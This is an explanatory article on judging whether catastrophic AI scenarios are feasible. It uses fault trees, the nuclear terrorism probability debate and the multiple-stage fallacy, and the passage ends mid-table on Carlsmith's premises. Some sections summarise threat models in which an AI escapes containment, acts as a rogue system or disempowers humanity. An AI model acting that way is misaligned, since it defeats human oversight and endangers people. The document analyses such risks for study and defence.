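# Obstacles and preconditions for catastrophic AI harm: how analysts judge whether a scenario is feasible

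## What does it mean to judge an AI catastrophe by its obstacles?

Researchers, companies and governments have described many ways artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a disaster. A terrorist group might use a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, criminals might use AI to break into the computers that run a power grid, or an AI system might act against its developers' wishes in a way that nobody can stop. Most of these scenarios have no close precedent, so it is hard to know how seriously to take them. One approach is to list what a scenario would need, such as money, a technical advance or a helpful insider, and ask how likely each is to be available.

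The approach comes from safety engineering. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual for NASA (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), traces it to the US aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s. Engineers started from an accident and worked backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They drew the result as a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks an outcome into conditions and links them with AND and OR. A 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents applied the technique on a large scale, and by 2016 researchers had drawn a fault tree for an AI catastrophe.

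### Terms

A *precondition* is something that must be true for a scenario to succeed. An *obstacle*, or barrier, is a precondition that the actor has not yet met. A *pathway* is one sequence of steps from a starting event to a harm, and the *endpoint* is the harm being assessed.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, for example by running programs, searching the web and sending messages, without a person approving each step. *Computing power* means the specialised chips that AI systems run on and the electricity that powers them. An agent that copied itself a thousand times would need enough of this resource to run a thousand copies.

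Analysts don't agree on how much harm counts as a *catastrophe*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the word for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global political order. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has a far lower threshold, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses *existential* for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, with extinction as the most obvious case. The definition affects judgements of feasibility because an attack that kills 50 people needs much less than one that kills millions. Evidence that extinction (the endpoint in a study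 by the research organisation RAND) would be very hard to cause is therefore little help in estimating the chance of a disaster on the scale set by California's law.

Obstacles fall into three broad groups. Resources are things an actor can hold or buy, such as money, computing power, equipment and materials. Technical advances are capabilities that the actor, or sometimes anyone, does not yet have. The third group is cooperation from others, such as a supplier who fills an order, an employee who opens a door or a bank that processes a payment. Such an *accomplice* may help knowingly or not, and may be another AI system. The groups overlap, since an actor might pay an expert for help or find a sympathetic one who will work for free.

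### The procedure

Published versions of the method differ. Stamatelatos and colleagues list eight steps for a fault tree, while *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses six, several of which concern calculation. Judging whether a scenario is feasible takes roughly seven steps.

1. Fix the actor and the endpoint. "Could AI cause a pandemic?" is too vague to answer. Murray and colleagues, who work mainly on cyberattacks, describe each scenario by its actor, its target and its type of attack. Their lists yield 560 combinations, so they keep a smaller set with the help of past incidents and plausibility. A hobbyist hacker, for example, will not typically attack a well-guarded military target.
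2. Write the pathway. For Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a well-formed scenario names the starting hazard and the preconditions around it, puts the events in causal order, marks where existing barriers may hold or fail, and states the final harm.
3. List the preconditions of each step. These include things that must be absent, such as a working alarm. Anything that would merely be useful to the actor stays off the list.
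4. Sort them into AND and OR. Conditions that must all hold are *conjunctive*. Where any one of several is enough, they are *disjunctive*.
5. Judge each against evidence: past incidents, tests of AI systems, trials that compare people with and without AI, and the estimates of experts. All of these have weaknesses. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard tests show whether an AI system has a capability, and not how likely anyone is to use it or with what result. Incident records often leave out the part that AI played, and experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to start from.
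6. Find the *bottleneck*, the step that most limits the pathway, so that easing it changes the outcome more than easing any other. Murray and colleagues look for it in each step's chance of success. Other researchers, whom they cite, look at cost, and count any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources.
7. Date the result. Trials with human participants and probing by experts apply to one AI model, and Murray and colleagues warn that such evidence quickly becomes obsolete. A statement that "AI cannot do this" is of little use unless it names the model and the month.

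### A museum theft

Suppose a gang of three wants to steal a small bronze from a museum. The actor is the gang, and the endpoint is that the bronze leaves the building and the gang still has it a week later. The pathway is to enter the gallery at night while the guards are elsewhere, open a locked display case, and drive away. A first list of preconditions has one entry from each of the three families. The gang needs money for a van and a bribe. It needs tools that can cut the case, and it does not yet know how to build them. It also needs an insider, a guard who will reveal when the gallery is empty.

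On this list the plan looks fully conjunctive, and a museum director might relax on learning that the gang has no cutting tools. But the guard also carries a key to the case, and for a little more money he will lend it. The tools were never a precondition in their own right. The precondition was an open case, and the gang has two ways to get one. The corrected tree reads as follows:

- The gang steals the bronze if ALL of these hold:
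  - it has money for the van and the bribe;
  - the guard reveals when the gallery is empty;
  - it can open the case, for which ANY ONE of these is enough:
    - cutting tools;
    - the guard's key.

*Substitution* means getting past one obstacle with a resource that belongs to another. Here, money and an accomplice replace a technical advance. Substitution is the main reason a list of obstacles can make a scenario look harder than it is, because the analyst lists the obvious means and forgets the purpose they served.

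The tree also separates necessary from sufficient conditions. A condition is *necessary* if the pathway cannot reach its endpoint without it. A set of conditions is *sufficient* if the endpoint follows once all of them hold. In the museum example, money is necessary because the gang needs it to pay for the van and the guard. The tools are not necessary, because a gang without them can get the key from the guard. No single item is sufficient. Fault tree analysts look for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of conditions that together produce the outcome. The museum has two, which both include money and the guard's information, plus either the tools or the key. The guard is the bottleneck because both sets depend on his information and one also depends on him for the key. Changing patrol times every night, and telling guards the times only when their shift begins, would therefore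 do a great deal more to protect the museum than thicker glass, which would help little.

Even then, "necessary" means necessary for the plan as written. A gang that hid a camera in the gallery could do without the guard's information, so the tree would need another OR. Stamatelatos and colleagues similarly warn that any fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic.

The museum example is a variation on one in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), in which the security specialist Bruce Schneier drew a tree of ways to open a safe, with made-up prices on its branches. For a thief without special equipment, the cheapest way is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the theft rises only to $60,000, presumably because the thief would now hire thugs to make threats. Blocking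 the cheapest route raises the cost of the theft by no more than the gap between that route and the next cheapest.

### Could it happen, and would anyone try?

Feasibility is whether an attempt would succeed. Likelihood also depends on whether anyone makes the attempt, and how often, so the museum may have been this easy to rob for twenty years without a single theft. Murray and colleagues separate the two by describing each scenario with four kinds of quantity: the number of actors who carry out this type of attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each necessary tactic works, and the damage from a success. (It is harder to say whether the chances of the separate steps can just be multiplied.) AI can affect all four. For example, a tool might let a criminal attempt a hundred attacks a year instead of five without making any of them more likely to work. Annual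 damage would then grow even though no obstacle had been removed. This is also why Touzet and colleagues insist that an AI system's capabilities are a source of risk and not a measure of it.

The obstacles depend on whether the actor is a person or an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues separate *malicious use*, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, from *rogue AIs*, systems that their makers cannot control. A person has hands, a legal identity and perhaps a bank account, but may lack skill, so the analyst looks at *uplift*, which is how much AI improves that person's chance of success compared with the tools available without it. An AI agent acting on its own may have the skill but lack nearly everything else, including any direct way to move physical objects. The evidence also differs, because analysts can estimate how often attacks by people succeeded before AI, whereas Murray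 and colleagues note that there is no such baseline for loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

The fault tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) combines the two questions for a case where the actor is an AI. The paper considers an AI that becomes far more intelligent than people in every respect by repeatedly improving itself. The tree has six conditions, all of which must hold for this catastrophe to occur. Three concern whether the AI could take control: such self-improvement is possible, somebody builds an AI capable of it, and containment fails. The other three concern whether it would then cause a catastrophe: its makers fail to give it safe goals, it does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

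Six necessary conditions are less reassuring than they may sound, because four of them are failures or absences of some protection and so hold unless somebody or something intervenes. Several can also be met in more than one way. For example, a project could build such an AI by different methods. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the tree because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain, and they acknowledge that AI might do great harm in ways the tree does not cover.

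### What a written pathway looks like

Chin describes pathways for six catastrophic risks. For each, Chin names a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps that connect them.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with relevant capabilities | Release of an agent | Mass injury and death |
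| Cyber offence | A model that can attack computer systems | A cyberattack | Damage to critical infrastructure and supply chains, more international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-hungry data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
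| Geopolitical | An unstable international environment | Almost any trigger | Conflict and war |

The biological pathway is the most conventional. A developer releases an AI tool for biological design, a malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release an agent, and people fall ill. Chin places possible defences upstream, by limiting what the tool can do, or downstream, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe. Chin's precedent is the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, whose sender had sophisticated laboratory equipment and the skill to use it. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others. They are evidence that one person could meet the preconditions for a small attack, but they do not show that the same preconditions would be enough to cause the several million deaths in Chin's definition of a catastrophe.

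Sudden loss of control is harder to describe step by step. Chin takes the pathway from a work of fiction and observes that people who argue for this scenario usually do not describe the physical steps. They argue that catastrophe is the default outcome once a superintelligent AI exists. In the terms used here, they claim that a very capable AI with the wrong goals is close to a sufficient condition for catastrophe, while sceptics want to know what happens between the hazard and the event. Chin's explanation is that the debate is mostly about preventing superintelligence or giving it safe goals, and the later steps matter less for either purpose.

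Gradual loss of control raises a different difficulty because people want its hazard, the spread of useful AI. In this scenario, AI displaces workers and leaves them unable to pay for basic needs. Few people would block useful AI from spreading, so Chin places most of the defences later, in how society absorbs the technology and supports displaced workers.

Chin assigns no probabilities and covers only one scenario for each risk, so the table is a starting point. An analyst would still have to list what each arrow in the flowcharts requires and check those requirements against evidence.

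### Why analysts use the method

Breaking a scenario into conditions turns a vague fear into claims that can be checked. In a small test of this, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities in one of their scenarios, having secretly falsified three of them along with the reasons given. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer in one field is weak evidence, but it is hard to imagine a similar test for the claim that AI will make cyberattacks "significantly" worse. Murray and colleagues also found that finer steps are easier to estimate but require the analyst to spell out specific routes to harm, and will inevitably miss some real ones.

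The method also helps show where people disagree. Chin cites a review which found that the literature of its time did not support the idea that publicly available language models significantly increase biological risk, and another study which found that recent models can give a motivated attacker significant guidance. These apparently conflicting findings both concern one precondition, knowledge, and cover models from different dates. Neither establishes whether an attacker could obtain materials or make a design work in practice, and people who disagree about knowledge may agree about those obstacles.

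Finally, a tree shows where a defence would help. Schneier made one for PGP, an email encryption program. Users at the time argued about whether its keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, because longer keys are harder to break. On the tree, breaking the key was among an attacker's least attractive options. It was easier to record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's computer, and a longer key would not have prevented either attack.

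## What happened when analysts listed the obstacles to nuclear terrorism?

Before researchers drew fault trees for AI, analysts used similar reasoning to judge whether a terrorist group could build a nuclear bomb and set it off in a city, which was also unprecedented. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American officials called this the gravest threat their country faced. The political scientist Mueller (2008) responded in *The Atomic Terrorist* by listing about twenty barriers that such a group would have to overcome. He repeated the list and its arithmetic in his book *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010), where he concluded that the likelihood of success is "vanishingly small". Other specialists looked at much the same facts and thought an attack within ten years was more likely than not.

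### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller examined the route that most specialists considered the most likely, in which a group obtains stolen uranium and makes a crude bomb from it. The barriers he listed fall into four stages.

| Stage | Barriers | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | 5 | The group finds a poorly guarded source and bribes insiders, who stay loyal and hand over genuine material |
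| Moving it | 2 | The group escapes pursuit, and its smugglers do not betray it for a reward |
| Making a bomb | 8 | A skilled, loyal team works for months without a serious mistake, a leak or a suspicious neighbour |
| Delivering it | 5 | The bomb crosses borders unnoticed, reaches accomplices in the target country and works |

Only one of the barriers, or perhaps two, concerns manufacturing the weapon. Most of the others concern secrecy and the loyalty of accomplices, and Mueller thought that securing these would also make the plot expensive. Two other analysts had estimated the total cost at $10 million. Mueller replied that bribes alone could easily cost ten times that, because an accomplice who learns the purpose of the plot can demand more money or betray the plotters to a government for money.

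He then estimated the group's chance of passing all twenty barriers by multiplying its chances at each one, warning that the exercise was tentative and perhaps only illustrative. If the group has an even chance at each barrier, which he considered absurdly generous, its chance of passing all twenty is one in 1,048,576. If it has one chance in three at each, which he thought somewhat more realistic, the result is one in 3,486,784,401.

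Multiplying the chances this way is valid only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier barriers have been overcome. Mueller tried to choose barriers that were mostly independent, such as equipping a workshop and recruiting people to work in it. He conceded that a few interact, but noted that even if the true odds were a thousand times higher than one in 3.5 billion, they would still be one in 3.5 million. He was not much worried about repeated attempts either. With a 50% chance of overcoming each barrier, a hundred attempts would have about a one in 10,000 chance of producing even one success, and governments would learn from each failure which gaps to close.

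The table does not cover stealing a finished weapon or receiving one from a state. Either route would involve fewer obstacles, but Mueller judged both less likely than the main route, because a thief would have to find a weapon and defeat its locks, and a state would have to trust terrorists with one of its most valuable possessions.

### Levi's argument about defence

Mueller drew heavily on Michael Levi, who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism* and had observed that terrorists must succeed at every stage of a plot, while the defence needs to succeed only once. Levi's illustration was much milder than Mueller's. It gave a group an 80% chance of passing each of ten barriers, which left it about an 11% chance of passing them all. Levi thought that a group facing even these odds might decide that a nuclear plot was too much of a stretch to try seriously.

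This argument links feasibility to the separate question of whether anyone would make the attempt. A defence that leaves each stage fairly easy to pass can still make the plot unattractive to a group that would have to risk nearly everything on it. Levi therefore looked at defensive measures together, as layers of one system. A border detector that misses most shipments may look useless on its own, but it adds to the risks plotters already face from police, informers and their own mistakes.

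Levi did not share Mueller's conclusion. He thought nuclear terrorism was a real possibility, and that good defences could make it less likely but not rule it out. He was also wary of calculating the odds, because he considered the subject so complex and poorly understood that numbers would normally be meaningless.

### Allison's reply

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defence, wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade was more likely than not if governments carried on as they were. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), he accused Mueller of misunderstanding probabilistic risk assessment and gave three reasons.

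One criticism was that a group would have to complete some of the twenty steps before it could begin trying to get the material, so the chance of passing those steps is 100% for any attempt under way. This is fair if the question is how likely a plot already in progress is to succeed, but the early steps should count in estimating how likely a newly formed group is to end up with a bomb.

Allison also denied that some of the steps were preconditions at all, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country.

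Allison's third objection was to Mueller's assumption that the theft would be discovered, so that police would be hunting for the material and governments would be offering large rewards. Allison pointed to 18 documented cases in which authorities had seized stolen weapons-usable material that nobody had reported missing. If nobody noticed the theft, at least four of the twenty barriers would all become much easier to overcome. But the 18 cases do not settle whether a theft large enough for a bomb would go unnoticed. By Mueller's count, the known thefts of highly enriched uranium added up to far less than one bomb would need, and a guard might notice a larger loss sooner.

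Allison also disputed the difficulty of the remaining stages. He reported that American weapons laboratories had built a crude device from commercially available components after a senator asked whether it could be done. This is good evidence that special components are not a barrier, but much weaker evidence that terrorists could build a device, because they would not have the laboratories' staff. On delivery, he compared the plotters to drug smugglers, who lost only about 13% of the cocaine passing through Mexico to seizures. Mueller cited losses of 35 to 70% for cocaine leaving South America, and added that a trafficker can absorb the loss of many shipments while a group with one bomb cannot.

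On motive, Allison recalled that most experts had believed terrorists wanted publicity more than deaths until the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Before September 2001, few people had imagined an attack on the United States that would kill thousands. He argued that an attack people call unimaginable may still be possible, because the word describes only the limits of their imagination.

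### Bunn's model

Matthew Bunn, a colleague of Allison's at Harvard, had already built a model with a different structure. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) covers four ways of getting a weapon or the material for one. For each, Bunn estimated how likely a group was to choose it and how likely it was to work if chosen.

| Route | Chance an attempt uses it | Chance it works | Product |
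|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Transfer by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

In each attempt, the group thus has a 20% chance of obtaining what it needs. Bunn gave it a 40% chance of then building a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating that bomb. Multiplying the three gives a 5.6% chance, or about one in 18, that the whole attempt succeeds.

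To convert this to a yearly risk, he assumed two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in any year, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or about 3.4%, and over ten years it is 29%.

Bunn presented these inputs as one plausible set and said that nobody could calculate the risk reliably. He had a little evidence for some of them. He knew of three to six attempts to acquire nuclear weapons or material over the previous fifteen years, which would imply a 10 to 20% chance per year that each group made an attempt. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. If the known attempts were the only ones, his model would give a risk of 11% to 21% per decade. He acknowledged that a 20% chance of success on the black market might seem too high, since sellers had often tried to pass off worthless items as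 bomb material. But he expected hand-held detectors to make buyers harder to fool. None of the known cases of stolen material seemed to have involved a real buyer, though competent thieves with real buyers may be the ones who don't get caught.

The model was more useful for comparing policies. Bunn supposed that better security at nuclear sites halved the success rate of thefts, cut the success rate on the black market by 40% and discouraged a fifth of attempts. The ten-year risk of nuclear terrorism then fell from 29% to 14%. He argued that the best place to intervene was where material is stored, because governments know where it is, whereas after a theft it could be anywhere.

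Bunn and Allison both added that the stakes justify action even if the odds are low. Allison thought it made relatively little difference to policy whether the chance of an attack was 1% or 20%. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1% chance per decade means an expected loss of $40 billion. But Mueller's odds are far below 1%. If there are six attempts a decade, as Bunn assumed, and each has Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success, the expected loss is about $23 million. The two sides would therefore have to narrow their disagreement about likelihood before the stakes could settle the dispute.

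### Why the estimates were so far apart

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates differed by a factor of up to a billion, from Mueller's one in 3.5 billion to Allison's better than one in two.

Some of that gap comes from comparing different things. Downes and Hobbs treat both figures as annual, but Mueller's is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and Allison's covers a decade. The sources also differ on the target. Mueller quotes Allison's 2004 forecast as one about an attack on America, while Allison described it in 2009 as covering any of the world's great cities. At Bunn's rate of six attempts per decade, Mueller's lower figure becomes about one in 580 million per decade, still more than eight orders of magnitude below Allison's. Mueller's higher figure, which assumes even odds at each barrier, becomes about one in 175,000,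 or about five orders of magnitude below Allison's. Mueller's choice between one half and one third at each barrier therefore accounts for more than three orders of magnitude of the gap.

The number of barriers has just as large an effect. Bunn multiplied three probabilities for each attempt, while Mueller multiplied twenty. A group would need about an 87% chance of passing each barrier on Mueller's list to match Bunn's 5.6%. Both 87% and 50% sound plausible for a step such as avoiding the suspicion of neighbours, and people have little experience to help them choose. Yet over twenty steps, that choice determines whether the estimated danger is serious or negligible.

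The length of such a list is also arbitrary. Mueller remarked that he could have divided some of his barriers further, and that his fifth could as easily have been three. If he had split the fifth into three and kept even odds throughout, he would have had 22 barriers, and the estimated chance of success would have fallen from one in a million to one in 4.2 million, although nothing about the plot had changed. An analyst who splits a step has to give the parts higher chances, so that their combined chance equals that of the original step. If every item gets the same standard chance, the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the steps.

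The two models also handle alternative routes differently. In Bunn's, a group can choose among four routes, and he expected it to choose the one it thought most likely to work. Mueller calculated the odds for only one route and discussed the others without calculating theirs. This difference probably matters less than the number of barriers, since both men thought a state was unlikely to supply a group, but a calculation for a single route leaves out the chance that a group switches to another.

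### What the absence of an attack shows

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb in the years since. How strongly this supports Mueller depends on how likely it would have been if each estimate were correct. The table gives these probabilities, assuming that the yearly risk stayed constant and, for Mueller, that groups made eleven attempts, in line with Bunn's rate. It also includes an estimate from the physicist Richard Garwin, who told the US Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year.

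| Estimate | Period without an attack | Chance of that if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller, even odds at each barrier | 2008–2026 | Over 99.99% |
| Bunn, 3.4% a year | 2006–2026 | About 50% |
| Allison, over 50% in a decade | 2004–2014 | Under 50% |
| Garwin, 20% a year | 2007–2026 | About 1.4% |

The absence of an attack is strong evidence against Garwin's estimate, but only weak evidence for Mueller's over Bunn's. Even on Bunn's figures, there was an even chance of twenty years without an attack, so a reader who initially found the two equally credible should now favour Mueller by about two to one. That is a small shift given how far apart their estimates are. The record also doesn't help in choosing between odds of one in a million and one in 3.5 billion, since no attack would be expected at either.

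Allison's forecast is harder to score because it depended on governments doing no more than they already were. Mueller complained that such a condition means a forecaster can never be proved wrong, since nobody can say afterwards what the "current path" was. He also noted that Allison had warned in 1995 of nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade ended. In his defence, Allison argued that a warning can prevent what it predicts. President Kennedy had feared a world of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s, and Allison credited that fear with prompting the treaties that kept the number below ten.

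According to Downes and Hobbs, governments held six years of international summits, ending in 2016, and spent billions of dollars on securing nuclear material. Mueller himself accepted that Russian stocks had become much safer. Nobody knows how many attacks, if any, these efforts prevented. The two camps continued to disagree. In 2017 the Cato Institute, an American think tank, still called the likelihood of terrorists acquiring a nuclear capacity "vanishingly low", while Bunn's list of publications, *Nuclear Terrorism Risks*, includes a 2021 article headed "Twenty Years After 9/11, Terrorists Could Still Go Nuclear".

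### Using the list without the odds

Downes and Hobbs concluded that nobody should assign an overall probability to nuclear terrorism. They call it a *virtual risk*, the risk scholar John Adams's term for dangers with too little data to support a meaningful probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but experts on nuclear terrorism have no past attacks to count and only loosely similar events to reason from, and more expertise does not make up for the missing data.

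They also doubted that the usual tool, an *event tree*, suited the problem. An event tree, such as Bunn's model, starts from an initial event and follows the possible steps forward, with a probability at each. Engineers use event trees for nuclear reactors, but terrorists, unlike reactor parts, look for ways around safety measures. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose and killed about as many people. A tree with fixed probabilities would have shown the fall in hijackings but missed the rise in other attacks. Bunn acknowledged this weakness, noting that groups might respond to better security by recruiting more people or buying better weapons.

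A related problem is that the analyst must enter into the tree how likely a group is to choose each route. That choice depends on the group's whole strategy, including which barriers it thinks it could pass, and this is much of what the analyst hoped to learn. Downes and Hobbs quote a US National Research Council report on bioterrorism, which likewise argued that an adversary's choices should be an output of the analysis rather than an input.

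They did not want to abandon models. A group of experts could work through the same tree, find the steps on which they disagree, and investigate each one with whatever method suits it. One such disagreement appears in a 2007 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. Its author called Bunn's calculation plausible but would have put another estimate of the risk about ten times lower because the material is so hard to acquire. That objection concerns one part of the tree, and records of thefts, inspections of storage sites and the results of police stings could help to assess it. Evidence could also help to show whether anyone would notice a theft, and the answer would change several of Mueller's barriers at once.

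## When can the chances of passing each obstacle be multiplied?

A single fact can affect several of Mueller's twenty barriers, so the chance of passing all of them may be very different from the product of the twenty individual chances. The same problem arises in any AI scenario with more than one step.

### The chain rule

For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a *conditional probability*, the chance of B if A has happened. Mathematicians call the formula the *chain rule*, and it extends to any number of events. For three, it becomes P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Suppose 40% of burglars who try to climb a wall succeed, and 70% of those who get over it can then force the door. A burglar's chance of doing both is 28%. Among all the burglars who try the wall, the share able to force the door might be only 45%, since those who fail to climb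 it are probably less fit and less well prepared.

Two events, such as two coin tosses, are *independent* if the occurrence of one does not change the chance of the other, so that P(B given A) is the same as P(B). An analyst can estimate each chance separately and multiply the results only if the events are independent. Passing one obstacle to a plot is usually not independent of passing another, because the same people face all of them with the same skills, money and luck.

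### What a shared cause does

If a plot has ten independent barriers and an actor has a 50% chance of passing each, the chance of passing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose the analyst does not know how able the actor is. There is a 20% chance that the actor is very able and passes each barrier 95% of the time. Otherwise the actor passes each one 38.75% of the time. The average for every barrier is still 50%, because 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3875 = 0.5. But the chance of passing all ten is now

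0.2 × 0.95^10 + 0.8 × 0.3875^10 ≈ 12%

which is more than a hundred times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the able actor, who passes all ten barriers about 60% of the time. The less able one almost never does.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst uses the right conditional chances:

| Barrier | Chance of passing it, given that the actor passed all the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50% |
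| 2nd | 60% |
| 3rd | 73% |
| 5th | 89% |
| 10th | 95% |

The chances rise because each success is evidence that the actor is very able. The probability that the actor is very able rises from 20% to 38% after one barrier, and reaches 96% after five. If an analyst multiplies 50% for each of the ten barriers, the result for the whole plot is far too low, even though 50% is correct for each barrier taken alone.

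Ability is only one possible shared cause. A bribed guard or a government that has stopped enforcing its rules may also help an actor past several obstacles. If the actor is an AI agent, one general skill, such as writing software, could help at nearly every step.

Links between obstacles can also lower the chance of passing them all. A group that spends money on bribes has less for equipment, and a noisy success at one stage may alert the police before the next. In the extreme case, passing one obstacle makes another impossible to pass. If an analyst knows only that a group has a 50% chance of passing each of ten obstacles, the chance of passing all ten could be anything from zero to 50%.

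### Several routes and several attempts

When any one of several routes is enough, the chance that at least one works is easiest to calculate from the chance that they all fail. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that they all fail is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one works is about 18%. Similarly, if a hundred independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A scenario that is very unlikely to succeed on any one occasion can therefore be likely to happen eventually if enough actors keep trying.

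Here a shared cause has the opposite effect. Suppose the 1% is the chance that a defence has a flaw any attacker could use. All hundred attempts would then succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one success would stay at 1% however many attempts there were. Similarly, ten routes at 2% each could have a combined chance as low as 2%, if they all depend on one flaw, or as high as 20%, if at most one of them can succeed. Ignoring a shared cause can therefore make a single plot with many steps look harder than it is, and many separate plots look more dangerous than they are.

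### The multiple-stage fallacy

A well-known dispute about multiplying concerns "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by the American forecaster Nate Silver on Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later reference article, lists the stages as a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%.

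By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Two remained, so on Silver's figures his chance should have been 25%. Bettors on prediction markets put it at about 75%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the case to illustrate what he named the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which is breaking an event into stages, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to reach a small number. This method can make almost any event look unlikely.

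Yudkowsky identified three errors behind it. The most important is failing to use conditional probabilities. If Trump was still in the race in March, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had pictured in August, and so more likely to pass the remaining stages. Similarly, the actor who has passed five barriers is probably capable. Silver certainly knew the chain rule, but Yudkowsky thinks people who only imagine a surprise revise their beliefs much less than they would if they saw it happen.

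Another error is to treat an optional stage as necessary. Yudkowsky thought this had played little part in Silver's estimate, but *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never needed to pass the sixth stage.

The remaining error is a preference for middling probabilities. The market price implied something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance at the convention. Few people would have given such high probabilities in advance, especially if they had read about the dangers of overconfidence. Someone who never gives a stage more than a 90% chance can't give an event with ten stages more than a 35% chance, and a sceptic can lower that limit by listing more stages.

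Silver's forecast is weaker evidence of a problem with multiplying than it may seem. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky accepted that a low initial estimate might not have been crazy. Correcting the last two stages to match the market, while leaving the first four at 50%, raises the original estimate only from 1.6% to 4.7%. Fortune (2016) reports that Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance in early January, before anyone had voted. In his account of what went wrong, quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver admitted that the early forecasts were not based on a statistical model. The six 50% figures were guesses, and a better formula for combining them would not have made them better supported.

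### The danger of leaving steps out

Yudkowsky concluded that people should not multiply chances in this way at all. His worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's roughly thirty-step estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive someone frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his figures were already conditional. For example, he had assumed that society had not collapsed when he estimated the chance that his cryonics company would go out of business. He had also considered alternative routes and found none that seemed nearly as likely as the main one.

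He agreed that it is hard to imagine a long run of successes properly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the difficulty with Kaufman's figures, which gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would improve the odds of most of the later steps. An analyst would have to make about thirty adjustments of this kind.

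Kaufman still thought that listing the steps does more good than harm. People who judge a project as a whole tend to overlook things that could go wrong, a habit psychologists call the *planning fallacy*. He pointed out that businesses regularly estimate how many potential customers will buy something by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works better than guessing the overall rate. That example supports a narrower conclusion than he drew. Businesses can count how many people reach each step and how many of those go on to the next, so their figures are already conditional, but nobody has such counts for an AI catastrophe.

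Carlsmith (2021) warned in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that leaving steps out can inflate an estimate. Someone who judges a scenario in one step, or in two or three large ones, may not notice how many separate things it requires. A vivid story makes this worse because of the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people find a detailed story more believable than a vague one even though each added detail can only lower its probability. Carlsmith adds that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and that some outcomes do need many things to go a certain way.

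### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the chain rule to estimate the probability that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can make plans, understand how having power would help them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He gave each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

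| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
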